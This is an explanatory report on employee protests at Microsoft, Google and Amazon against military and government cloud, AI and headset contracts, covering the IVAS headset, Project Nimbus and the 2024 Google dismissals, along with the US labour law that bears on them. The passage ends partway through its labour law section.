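# Tech worker protests against military and government cloud contracts, 2019–2024

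## Why did Microsoft keep its Army headset contract when employees objected?

Between 2019 and 2024, employees of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, tried to stop their companies from selling cloud computing, AI and headsets to armed forces and governments. Most of these disputes concerned cloud contracts, under which a seller supplies computing power, storage and software, including AI tools, from its own data centres. The engineers who build such a service rarely know what a given customer will run on it. Apart from the law and the contract, the main limit on the customer is the seller's acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may not do with the service.

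The protesters had a precedent in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. After a whistleblower revealed that Google was working on it, about a dozen engineers resigned, and Google promised in June 2018 not to renew the contract, according to BuzzFeed News in *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract*. Google soon published its AI Principles, in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, for surveillance outside "internationally accepted norms", or for purposes that breach international law and human rights, as Nextgov reported in *Microsoft workers urge company to pass on JEDI*. Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025.

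In October 2018 Google also withdrew from bidding for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a ten-year, single-supplier Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI Principles and that it lacked the clearances for classified data (*Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, Scientific American). Protesting workers treated the withdrawal as a second victory, but it is hard to establish that it was one, since Google might have had to drop out anyway without the clearances.

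### From JEDI to the headset

Microsoft bid for JEDI. On 12 October 2018, a group calling itself "Employees of Microsoft" published an open letter on Medium asking the company not to bid, but bidding had closed a few hours earlier, as FedScoop noted in *'Don't bid on JEDI,' employees tell Microsoft* (2018). The group did not say how many people had signed. Microsoft said it could not verify the letter, though Medium confirmed to The Hill that Microsoft employees had written it (*Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract*).

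In the JEDI letter, employees objected to the purpose of the project, which a Pentagon official had described as "truly about increasing the lethality of our department". They also objected to its secrecy, writing that the contract was so large and so closely held that it was "nearly impossible to know what we as workers would be building". They wanted Microsoft to adopt principles modelled on Google's.

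Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, replied on 26 October in *Technology and the US military*, a blog post that followed a question-and-answer session with staff. He was writing about JEDI and about military work in general. The Army awarded Microsoft the headset contract the following month, and the employees who objected to it in February 2019 were partly answering Smith. The leadership had therefore told staff publicly what its position on such work was before the headset protest began, although later coverage often presented Smith's post as a response to that protest.

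Smith set out that position as three convictions. The first was that the people who defend the United States should have the country's best technology, including Microsoft's. The company had worked with the Defense Department for four decades. The second was that AI raises new ethical questions about weapons and warfare, including the ability of weapons to act autonomously, and that Microsoft should use its knowledge and voice to address them through "civic and democratic processes". Smith argued that a company that left the market would have less influence over how the military used the technology. The third was that Microsoft did not expect every employee to agree, and those who objected to a project could move to another team with help from the personnel department.

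The second conviction depends on civilian control of the US military, which Smith attributed to the executive branch, Congress and the courts. If that control works, a company worried about autonomous weapons can raise its concerns with those authorities and lobby for better laws while it keeps selling to the military. Smith cited Microsoft's record of lobbying on government surveillance and cyber weapons. His post names no military contract whose terms Microsoft had changed by taking part in it, so the company was still only promising that engagement would give it influence over such contracts.

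### The letter of February 2019

The headset, called the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), was based on HoloLens, a commercial Microsoft product that overlays computer graphics on the wearer's view. In November 2018 the Army awarded Microsoft $479 million to develop prototypes and might later buy more than 100,000 headsets, CNN reported.

On 22 February 2019 a group calling itself "Microsoft Workers" wrote to Smith and to Satya Nadella, the chief executive. Axios published the full letter in *Microsoft workers again upset about US military work* (2019). The signers' main claim was that Microsoft had licensed technology to the military before but had "never crossed the line into weapons development" until IVAS. They quoted the contract's stated objective, a single platform on which soldiers could "Fight, Rehearse, and Train" with "increased lethality, mobility, and situational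 awareness".

Although the headset itself fires nothing, the Army wanted it for combat as well as for navigation, communication and training. *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), describes a wireless link that fed the picture from a soldier's gun sight into the headset's display, and says the Army aimed to help soldiers "detect, identify, and engage the enemy with direct fires". Whether or not the headset counts as a weapon, the signers seem to have been right about what mattered to them, which was that Microsoft was adapting a product for combat rather than selling the Army the same word processor everyone else uses. They also claimed that the display would turn war into a "video game" and distance soldiers from killing, but this was a prediction about psychology, and they offered no evidence for it.

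In the letter, employees demanded that Microsoft cancel the IVAS contract. They also demanded that it stop developing weapons technology of any kind and commit to this in a public acceptable use policy, and that it appoint an independent, external ethics board with the power to enforce the policy and publicly confirm whether the company was complying.

The signers made the third demand because they had a low opinion of AETHER, Microsoft's internal process for reviewing the ethics of AI. They called it opaque to workers and "clearly not robust enough to prevent weapons development", and cited IVAS as proof. IVAS does not quite prove that, because AETHER's reviewers could have examined the project and approved it, in which case the process worked and the signers disagreed with the result. The signers had no way to tell whether this had happened, which is why they called the process opaque.

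The letter's best argument is probably about transfers. Smith had offered to let objectors move to other work. The signers replied that this helps only engineers who know what their work is for. Many had contributed to HoloLens before the Army contract existed, in the belief that it would help architects design buildings, surgeons train or people learn the piano. By November 2018 their work was already in the headset, and changing teams would not remove it. On this view, the acceptable use policy was needed both to restrain customers and so that engineers could know beforehand how their code might be used.

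By the organisers' highest count, about one in 500 Microsoft employees signed. BuzzFeed News counted more than 50 signatures on 22 February, about 0.04 per cent of a staff of over 130,000. Within days the organisers told CNN that they had more than 100. The following week the workers reported over 250, or about 0.2 per cent, on their Twitter account, which Task & Purpose cited in *'We do not want to become war profiteers'*. The counts come from the organisers and the signers stayed anonymous, so no outsider could check the numbers. Anonymity also suggests that people thought signing was risky. If so, more employees sympathised than signed, but nobody measured how many more.

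### Voters' representatives or the people who build it

Nadella responded on 25 February, at a trade fair in Barcelona. He told CNN that Microsoft had made a principled decision not to "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". He said the decision did not depend on what some of the staff thought, whether they numbered 50 or "even 100,000". By that reasoning, Microsoft would have given the same answer even if three-quarters of its staff had signed.

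The argument is strong. Voters choose the government that runs the Army, and Congress pays for the Army's equipment. If a few firms control a technology that the Army needs, their employees can block an elected government's decision by refusing to work on it, though voters never gave them that power. The signers called themselves a "global coalition", so some of them presumably could not vote in American elections. The Army made its own case less forcefully. Its undersecretary, Ryan McCarthy, told reporters that week that the service needed a conversation with Silicon Valley and with the country, and hoped that the "best and brightest" would want to build systems for it, Task & Purpose reported.

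Still, democratic authority supports a weaker conclusion than the one Nadella drew. It entitles the Army to ask for a company's technology but does not oblige any particular company to sell. By Smith's own account, Microsoft had "readily decided" to pursue JEDI, which was a choice, and Google had made the opposite choice under the same elected government.

*Microsoft's Moral Abdication*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, makes two further objections. First, it argues that "withhold" was the wrong word, because Microsoft was developing new technology to make soldiers more lethal, not being asked to hand over something it already had. Second, it argues that scientists remain responsible for how a government uses their work even when that government is a democracy. It cites napalm and the atomic bomb, though it says IVAS is not comparable to the bomb. The post grants that Microsoft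 might have thought the matter through and decided in favour of IVAS, which could perhaps have helped soldiers tell combatants from civilians. It objects to Microsoft treating the fact that its customer was an elected government as a reason not to think the matter through.

Nadella's reply addressed the employees' demand that Microsoft cancel the contract, which would have set the company's judgement against the government's. Employees also wanted engineers to be told in advance what their work might be used for. That would not have taken any authority away from Congress or the Army, but neither Nadella's remarks nor Microsoft's short statements to reporters dealt with it.

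The other standard argument against refusing is that a rival will supply the same thing. The employees who wrote the JEDI letter had already answered this argument, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes their reply in *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract*. If another company picked up the contract, they wrote, "we would ask workers at that company to do the same". They added, "A race to the bottom is not an ethical position."

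That reply contains two claims. The first is the moral claim that a wrong act does not become right because somebody else is willing to do it. This holds whatever the market looks like, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that arming a democracy is not wrong. The second is the practical claim that refusal can spread from firm to firm until the buyer runs out of suppliers. JEDI was a poor test of this because, when Google withdrew, Amazon was the favourite, IBM was preparing a bid and Oracle was fighting the terms of the competition. Microsoft won the contract in October 2019, and the Pentagon cancelled it in July 2021.

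Microsoft's executives justified keeping the headset contract with their argument about elected institutions. There is no clear reason to doubt their sincerity, since Smith had published a version of the argument before the contract existed. Microsoft was also still competing for JEDI in February 2019, and cancelling an Army contract on moral grounds was unlikely to help its bid to the same department. This is an inference, as no executive gave it as a reason. The pressure from employees was also light. Microsoft received a letter from a few hundred people whose names it did not know, but did not face resignations like those at Google over Maven. It replied mildly that it appreciated feedback, whereas in 2025 it dismissed employees who protested over its work for Israel.

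Microsoft employees also protested work for a civilian agency. In October 2019, some circulated a letter against a contract worth roughly $200,000 between GitHub, Microsoft's software-development subsidiary, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). GitHub's chief executive defended the renewal, conceded that the company did not know which projects the agency used the software for, and pledged $500,000 to groups that help immigrants (Bergen and Bass, 2019, *Microsoft Employees Call for an End to GitHub's ICE Contract*).

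### What became of the headset

The employees were protesting against a $479 million contract for IVAS prototypes, dated November 2018, although the prospect of a very large order was already public. The Army signed a separate production agreement in 2021, worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years, as Thubron reported in *DoD agency warns $22 billion Army/Microsoft HoloLens deal could be waste*. Accounts of IVAS tend to confuse the two. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* (2025) dates the larger agreement to November 2018 as well.

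A year into the production agreement, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that the Army had surveyed soldiers who tried the headset and had changed the design in response, but had never set a minimum level of user acceptance. Without one, the auditors warned, the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on equipment that soldiers "may not want to use". The Army planned to buy 121,500 units. It disputed the finding, arguing that its regulations already covered user acceptance. Army Secretary Christine Wormuth spoke of "a bit of an over characterization" in Breaking Defense's *Wormuth pushes back on scathing IG report on Army's IVAS goggle program* (2022).

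Congress had meanwhile withheld $350 million of procurement money until the headset went through operational testing. This was the civilian control Smith had appealed to, and it had some force, but it concerned cost and performance. The auditors' remit did not cover whether a software company's engineers should help make infantry more lethal.

The Army bought 5,000 headsets of the first version in 2022 and 5,000 of the second in 2023. Soldiers reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea, symptoms that the Congressional Research Service notes some users of commercial headsets also experience. Microsoft then built a third version, IVAS 1.2, with a redesigned display, and the Army scheduled an operational assessment for April 2025. In February 2025 Microsoft asked to transfer the contract to Anduril, a defence technology company. The Army agreed in April and cancelled the assessment, and according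 to DOT&E it does not intend to test, produce or field any IVAS variant.

*Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), by the congressional audit office GAO, estimates that the programme cost $1.8 billion, so most of the $21.9 billion was never spent. The Army got nearly 10,000 headsets for that money and is putting them into storage, though it may keep some for testing. GAO's annual assessment, which Army Times covered in *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026), adds that the third version had not properly fixed the headset's weight or its poor performance in low light, and that soldiers found the product less useful than their existing equipment. In *Statement of Ms. Carmen Malone, Assistant Inspector General for Audit*, Malone (2026) blamed the Army's rapidly changing requirements, which pushed the programme towards immature technology. These explanations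 all concern the product and how the Army bought it, not the employees' letter, which was six years old when Microsoft gave up the contract.

The handover bears on the argument about rivals. Five months after it, the Army awarded $159 million to Anduril and $195 million to Rivet, a start-up, for prototypes under a successor programme called Soldier Borne Mission Command, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025). Elbit Systems of America later joined as a third supplier. Asking workers at the next company to refuse is a weak strategy when that company is a defence contractor, whose staff presumably expected to do military work. Consumer technology companies are still involved, though, since Anduril developed its display glasses with Meta and Oakley. This evidence is also from 2025. In 2019 HoloLens may have been much harder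 to replace, and a refusal then might have delayed the Army for some years, although the project did not produce a usable headset anyway.

As of late 2026, the successor is still at the prototype stage. Army Rangers tried Anduril's first version in the summer, and the company has since redesigned the equipment for night use, an Anduril executive said in DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026). By October, Rivet had delivered 70 prototype smart glasses (Terrill, 2026, *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*). Elbit's American company, now called Twenty-Six Defense, had also shown a headset by then (Terrill, 2026, *Twenty-Six Defense unveils new soldier-worn tech*). Anduril expects tests of its redesigned system to begin in late January or early February 2027. The Army could choose a supplier and award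 a production contract in fiscal 2028.

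## What did Project Nimbus sell to Israel, and could Google and Amazon control its use?

Project Nimbus is a cloud contract with the whole Israeli government, whose agencies decide what to run on the service. Microsoft's engineers, by contrast, could read in their company's contract what the U.S. Army wanted the headset for. Israel's Finance Ministry announced in April 2021 that Google and Amazon had won the $1.2 billion Nimbus contract over competitors that included Microsoft. The ministry said it would serve "the government, the defense establishment and others", according to The Intercept's *Documents Reveal Advanced AI Tools Google Is Selling to Israel* (2022). The military was therefore an announced customer from the beginning, and the later dispute was about what it does with the service.

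The contract runs for an initial seven years. Israel could extend it to 23 years, "with limited ability for Google to walk away", according to an internal Google report disclosed in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn't Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). Both companies built data centres inside Israel, so the data stays in the country and under Israeli law. Nimbus was also a way into a larger market. Before bidding, Google estimated that an Israeli data centre could earn $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027 from the military, banks and companies such as the drug maker Teva.

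Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has described Nimbus as a request for proposals from the Finance Ministry. The ministry, quoted by KQED, says it leads the project with bodies including the National Cyber Directorate, the Defence Ministry and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). Google's internal reports also mention work for Shin Bet, the domestic security service. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) revealed that Israel also requires arms makers to buy cloud services from the two companies.

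In July 2022 The Intercept reported, based on training materials from a portal for Nimbus users, that Google was supplying the full set of machine-learning tools in its commercial cloud. The tools could detect faces, sort images by content and track objects, and Google claimed they could also judge emotions from pictures, speech and writing. Most of the materials were standard documents that Google gives any cloud customer, and they contained no details of how Israeli agencies planned to use the tools.

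Google has much more control over some of these tools than others. Cloud Vision is a ready-made model that Google limited so that it can detect a face in a picture but cannot identify the person. AutoML lets customers train new models on their own data, so an agency with labelled photographs could try to build the recognition tool that Google left out. The agency could then download the model and run it on its own devices, disconnected from the cloud. Google could not see or stop that use, even if the contract prohibited it.

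### How a seller could limit its customer

A cloud company can prevent a particular use only if its contract lets it set conditions, its acceptable use policy forbids that use, it knows enough about what the customer is running to notice a breach, and it has the power to suspend the service. In Project Nimbus, there is evidence of a problem with each of these requirements.

Google knew before it bid that it would have little say over the contract. Edward du Boulay, a company lawyer, told executives in December 2020 that winning meant accepting "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government" and that the government could change the terms unilaterally, according to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024). Israel then adjusted Google's and Amazon's service agreements, and an official overview of the contract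 states that only the adjusted terms apply. The Finance Ministry calls those terms confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with Google's usual ones. Google has nonetheless told the press that its own terms govern Nimbus, and Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told staff the same at a meeting in October 2024. When The Intercept asked about the adjusted terms, a spokesperson would not discuss them and said Google had been "very clear" about the terms and policy that govern Nimbus.

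Google is probably right that its acceptable use policy applies in some form, since The Intercept also reports that the government agreed to it. The policy forbids customers to violate "the legal rights of others". But Google's staff seem to have seen it mainly as a ban on content such as sexual imagery and computer viruses. They rated the risk of a breach as "relatively low" because they did not expect the government to post such content, and they expected any conflict between Google's terms and Israel's requirements to be settled in Israel's favour. The tender also entitled agencies to use the services for any purpose lawful for them, under Israel's exclusive jurisdiction, and the ban on violating legal rights is much weaker if Israeli law determines what those rights are.

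Even a strict policy would have been hard to enforce, because Google expected to have "very limited visibility" into what agencies did. One employee complained to The Intercept in 2022 that Google had "no technical capacity to monitor" its cloud customers, who "could be doing anything". Several told TIME in 2024 that, for privacy reasons, the company sees little of what governments do on its infrastructure. A hospital or tax office, for example, would be unlikely to store its records on Google's machines if Google's staff could read them. Nimbus also limited what some employees could tell the company. According to Google's internal reports, a team of Israeli employees with security clearances would receive information from the government that they could not share with Google. Some people at Google may therefore know more about military use than the colleagues who enforce its policies.

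The contract also bars Google and Amazon from suspending service. Shortly after the award, reporters asked a Finance Ministry lawyer whether Google could ever end the service. He replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no." The companies may not shut down services in response to a boycott or deny them to particular government bodies, as Breese notes in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026), so neither could supply the health ministry but refuse the army.

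In October 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. They reported that the ban on restricting service holds even if Israel breaks the companies' terms of service, and that a company that cut Israel off would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Officials had worried that employees or shareholders might push the companies to cut Israel off. Google declined to comment on which demands it had accepted, and said the article falsely implied a change in the terms that govern Nimbus. Amazon said it does not discuss customers without their consent or "have visibility into their workloads". The Finance Ministry said both companies had "stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests", and would not disclose them.

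Israel had an understandable reason to want such terms. A state that moves its records onto two foreign companies' machines depends on them, and Google had given up Maven only three years earlier after its employees protested. But under these terms, neither company could end Nimbus, as the workers in the No Tech for Apartheid campaign wanted, without breaking its contract.

The leaked contract also covers orders from foreign courts. If a court orders one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel, the company must send Israel a payment whose amount matches the dialling code of the country concerned, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). Israeli officials noted that their demands "might collide" with American law. Neither company would say whether it had made such a payment. Amazon said it had no processes "to circumvent our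 confidentiality obligations", and Google called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong". The Finance Ministry said it was "baseless" to suggest that Israel compels companies to break the law.

Google therefore had the most control before it signed. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy it hired to assess the deal, advised it to withhold machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. Google would then not have needed to monitor how the military used those tools. It apparently did not take the advice, since the 2022 training materials mention courses for the Defence Ministry. Google's own staff had recommended that it seek further assurances from Israel on human rights, but The Intercept could not establish whether Israel gave any.

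### Google's description and the evidence of military use

Google says that Nimbus is for ministries that use its commercial cloud, and that the contract is not "directed at" very sensitive or classified work, or at "military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". In early April 2024 its spokesperson gave finance, healthcare, transport and education as examples of these ministries. Later that month TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry* described a draft contract, dated 27 March 2024, between Google and the Defence Ministry. Google's August statement to TIME no longer included the examples.

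According to the draft, the ministry already had a "landing zone", a secure entry point for storing data on Google's cloud and using its AI services. The ministry wanted Google's help to give several units access. Google would charge more than $1 million for this work, with a 15 per cent discount under Nimbus. Neither side had signed the copy TIME saw, but a Google employee had written in a comment on it that the signatures would be "completed offline". Google declined to comment further, and the ministry did not respond.

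The draft does not prove Google's statement false. A defence ministry has administrative work such as payroll and warehousing, and Google's internal reports describe Nimbus as covering only unclassified work for the ministry and Shin Bet. They assign classified work to a separate contract, code-named Natrolite, about which Google would not answer questions. But the protesters were asking how the customer uses Nimbus, and Google's statement addresses only what the contract is "directed at". Israel's contract overview lets agencies "make any use of any service" in the catalogue, and Google could see little of that use. Google's statement does not quite promise that no intelligence unit used Nimbus, and the company was in no position to promise it.

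In January 2021, some of Google's staff warned in a report that the company's cloud services could facilitate human rights violations, "including Israeli activity in the West Bank", and damage its reputation. The New York Times revealed parts of the report in December 2024. The report proves that Google knew of the risk, but it is not evidence that the harm occurred. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that a claimant could have a case if Google "knew or should have known" that its software might be used in serious violations. However, there is almost no precedent for holding a software supplier responsible for what an army does. Google answered The Intercept's questions about the report by repeating its statement from the year before.

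Israeli officials have spoken more openly than Google about military use. Gaby Portnoy, who then headed the National Cyber Directorate, told a conference in February 2024 that the Nimbus cloud was helping Israeli forces in combat, but declined to say how. +972 Magazine reported that a commander in the army's computing unit credited the companies' cloud and AI services with "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. Several security sources told the magazine that the army uses Nimbus infrastructure extensively. The digital rights group EFF cites an earlier +972 report that the army had put intelligence on Amazon's cloud because the surveillance data from Gaza no longer fit on its own servers.

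According to internal Google documents reported by the Washington Post and summarised by The Verge, an employee in Google's cloud division also passed on the IDF's requests for access to AI within weeks of the start of the war, and another warned that Israel would turn to Amazon if Google was slow. It seems safe to conclude that the army used both companies' services during the war, because the accounts from both sides of the contract are consistent. However, officials have an interest in praising a project that their agencies help to run, and outsiders cannot question anonymous sources.

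In November 2026 The Guardian reported that early in 2024 the IDF had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv, to analyse them with Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition. The IDF had reportedly used Rekognition to look for both hostages and suspected militants. Amazon repeated that it had no "visibility" into customers' workloads, and the IDF told The Jerusalem Post that it does not comment on services related to operational needs (*IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*). ynet's *יוצרי הסרט נז"א* (2026) pointed out that The Guardian relied on leaked documents that it did not show in the article. It is unclear whether the project ever became operational, according to BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a summary of a Haaretz report.

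None of these reports ties either company's cloud to a particular air strike or arrest. TIME wrote in April 2024 that there was no evidence that Israel was using Google's cloud for targeting. People who suspect a link are inferring it. Israeli media have reported that the army selects targets in Gaza with AI, such a system probably needs a lot of computing power, and the army rents computing power from Google and Amazon. The inference is plausible, but the army also has its own servers and was a customer of Microsoft. If Google and Amazon cannot see what the army runs, they cannot rule the link out. EFF wrote to both companies in late 2024 to ask about Nimbus. It reported that more than a year and a half later, Amazon had not replied and Google had repeatedly promised an answer.

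### What Microsoft did in 2025

Microsoft lost the competition for Nimbus, reportedly in part because Google and Amazon accepted Israel's conditions. Microsoft sold cloud services to the Defence Ministry under separate contracts, which were subject to its standard terms. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing and processing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, Azure (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The unit's unofficial motto for the project was "a million calls an hour", according to CTech.

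Microsoft had already investigated after employees and the public raised concerns about Gaza. Microsoft (2025) stated that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people. It conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other providers' clouds. The Guardian's allegations were more precise, and on 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to examine them.

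On 25 September, Brad Smith told Microsoft employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit within Israel's Defence Ministry. Microsoft cut off particular subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, saying that it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. It kept its cybersecurity work for Israel, and Smith did not announce an end to its other business with the ministry. He did not name the unit, and Microsoft would not confirm to AP that it was Unit 8200.

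Smith wrote that Microsoft had never opened the ministry's content. The reviewers used Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements and internal messages, and found that the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands supported parts of The Guardian's report. Google and Amazon presumably keep similar records for billing, so they should be able to see some of what a customer does, such as how much storage it rents and which tools it pays for. But Microsoft's first review found no breach, and the company recognised one only after journalists described what the unit was storing.

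Smith thanked The Guardian and explained that its sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access". He told employees he knew many of them cared about the subject, but he did not say their protests had influenced the decision. He also wrote that Microsoft is not a government and that, like every company, "we decide what products and services to offer". In 2019 Nadella had defended the headset contract by saying Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions elected in democracies. Israel's government is also elected, so by 2025 Microsoft evidently accepted that an elected customer could break its rules and lose a service.

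It is unclear how much Microsoft's suspension hindered the surveillance. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Israel planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud. The Nimbus contract forbids Amazon from suspending service as Microsoft did.

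## Why did Google dismiss about 50 employees in April 2024, and was it lawful?

Google said it dismissed the employees for disrupting its offices. The employees said it was punishing them for opposing Project Nimbus. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces the law on collective action by private-sector workers, has published no ruling on the dispute. Google probably has a strong case under current law against the people who refused to leave its offices and a less certain one against the others.

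### Three years of campaigning

The campaign began on 12 October 2021, when The Guardian published a letter in which anonymous Google and Amazon workers condemned the Nimbus contract. They wrote that more than 90 people at Google and more than 300 at Amazon had signed it internally. Two advocacy groups, MPower Change and Jewish Voice for Peace, helped turn the letter into No Tech for Apartheid, a lasting campaign to get both companies to drop the contract.

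Ariel Koren, a marketing manager at Google, was one of the campaign's best-known organisers. She said Google retaliated by telling her to move to Brazil or lose her job. The NLRB dismissed her complaint, and she resigned in August 2022. Campaign demonstrators also interrupted an Amazon cloud conference in July 2022 and rallied outside Google and Amazon offices that September.

Campaign members at Google raised their concerns with leadership, spoke at company meetings and handed out leaflets from tables in the offices, according to *Google worker says the company is 'silencing our voices'* (Kerr, 2024). These methods reached only some of the staff. Zelda Montes, a software engineer at Google-owned YouTube, joined in 2022 but first heard of Nimbus about six months before the sit-ins. The campaign said no executive had responded to its concerns in three years.

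Amazon workers made up most of the signers of the first letter, but the April 2024 confrontation took place at Google. Amazon has said very little publicly about Nimbus.

In March 2024 a Google Cloud engineer interrupted a company presentation at an Israeli technology conference in New York, shouting, "I refuse to build technology that empowers genocide." Google dismissed the engineer within days. The sit-ins followed about six weeks later.

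### The sit-ins and the dismissals

On 16 April 2024, more than 100 people protested at Google's offices in New York, Seattle and Sunnyvale, California. In New York and Sunnyvale, some of them sat in for nearly ten hours while others streamed the protest online (Alba and Love, 2024, *Sundar Pichai fires 28 Google workers for staging sit-in protest*). The Sunnyvale group occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, and other workers gathered on the same floor to support them.

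Montes, who was in New York, told Kerr that the protesters hung a 15-foot banner down an open staircase and sat playing Uno. Security staff told them to leave or face arrest, but the police came only about eight hours later, when most people had gone home. They arrested Montes and three others who still refused to leave. In total, police arrested nine people at the two sites for trespassing.

Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 20 more the following week, according to National Review. The commonly cited total of "about 50" comes from the campaign's 22 April statement, and Google declined to confirm it.

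Google publicly accused the protesters of "physically impeding other employees' work", keeping colleagues out of its facilities and refusing several requests to leave. Its email to Montes cited the code of conduct and the policy on "harassment, discrimination and retaliation". Chris Rackow, the head of global security, warned staff in a memo that anyone who expected Google to overlook such conduct should "think again", according to Axios' *Google fires 28 employees over protest of cloud contract with Israel*. Google also said most of the people behind the campaign did not work for it.

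Pichai told staff that the workplace was not for politics, and Google then dismissed more people, according to a headline carried by Data Center Knowledge's *Fired Google Workers Who Protested Israel Deal File Complaint With Labor Board*. Rackow had objected to what the protesters did in the offices. Pichai also objected to the kind of subject they had raised, which makes it more plausible that their cause contributed to their dismissal. That alone would not make the dismissals unlawful, because an employer may generally keep politics out of its offices.

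It is unclear how much disruption the protesters caused. Occupying Kurian's office stopped him from using it, but a card game beside a staircase may not have obstructed anyone. One worker told Alba and Love that the protesters had left as soon as security asked them to and had not got in anyone's way. That cannot be true of the nine people police arrested, but it may be true of those who came to support them.

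In its statement of 17 April, No Tech for Apartheid (2024) also accused Google of dismissing everyone it could associate with the protest, including some who "did not directly participate". Google said that everyone it dismissed had been directly involved. The two accounts may differ partly over what counts as taking part. Google could honestly count a worker who stood outside Kurian's office for a few minutes as involved, even if that worker honestly denied joining the sit-in. But employees told Alba and Love that some of those dismissed had been outside the buildings, and that security staff had scanned only some protesters' badges. Google has not published its evidence about individuals, so outsiders cannot check which account is right.

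The campaign continued after the dismissals. In June 2024 it announced that more than 1,100 people had pledged not to take jobs or internships at Google or Amazon until both companies left Nimbus. The signers described themselves as science and engineering students and young workers from over 120 universities. Because people could sign without turning down an actual job offer, the pledge is better evidence of opinion on campuses than of any difficulty in recruiting.

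### What US law protects

American private employers can dismiss most employees for any reason that no law forbids. The constitutional right to free speech restricts only the government, so it did not protect the protesters from Google. Their main hope was the National Labor Relations Act, which gives employees, with or without a union, the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection". The NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike* cites a 1962 case in which the Supreme Court protected workers without a union who had walked out because their workplace was too cold.

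An employer may not dismiss, discipline or threaten employees for what lawyers call protected concerted activity. The NLRB's *Concerted Activity* lists examples, including circulating a petition for better hours, refusing together to work in unsafe conditions, and taking problems at work to a government agency or the press. To qualify, employees must be acting together or on behalf of others, and they must be trying to improve their position as employees. Even then, they can lose protection because of how they act.

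The Google protesters were plainly acting together, but it is much harder to show that they were trying to improve their position as employees, since their main demand concerned a customer. The Supreme Court said in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) that the link between a group's activity and its members' interests as employees can become too "attenuated" for the law to protect the activity. The NLRB has generally treated decisions about products, customers and business strategy as management's to make. In 2016, for example, it found that the law did not protect staff of a dance institute who had pressed their employer to serve its community better.

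John Logan, a professor of labour at San Francisco State University, described the best counterargument to Alba and Love. Technology workers could say that the use of what they build is a key workplace issue, and that they should be able to protest it together. Microsoft's engineers felt something similar in 2019 when their work on HoloLens was used in an Army headset. The precedents give this argument little support, and it would be hard to limit. Almost every decision about what to sell, and to whom, affects what some employee's work is for, so labour law would end up covering most of what managers decide.

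But the protesters may not need to win that argument if one of their aims was a better workplace. In *Home Depot* (2024), the NLRB protected an employee who refused to remove "BLM", for Black Lives Matter, from a work apron, because the message grew out of employees' joint complaints about racism in that store. *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (Labor Relations Update, 2026) explains that working conditions only had to be "an objective", even if other objectives were more important. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the decision in 2025, but on other grounds.

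The *Home Depot* ruling did not protect political protest in general. Proskauer's *When Protesting Is Not Protected* describes an August 2024 case in which the NLRB found that bar staff who joined Black Lives Matter demonstrations in their free time were not acting for mutual aid or protection. Both cases involved support for Black Lives Matter, but only the Home Depot employee had tied it to a dispute at work.

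### When a sit-in loses protection

Even if the Google protesters could show that they were also protesting about their working conditions, they would still have to defend the sit-in. The Supreme Court has ruled that the law does not protect a sit-down strike, in which employees stay on the premises and refuse to work. For shorter or less obstructive stoppages, the NLRB weighs ten factors from its *Quietflex* decision (2005). They include why the employees stopped work, whether they were peaceful, whether they interfered with production or kept the employer out of its property, whether they had another way to raise their grievances, and whether anyone warned them to leave or face dismissal (D.C. Circuit, 2015).

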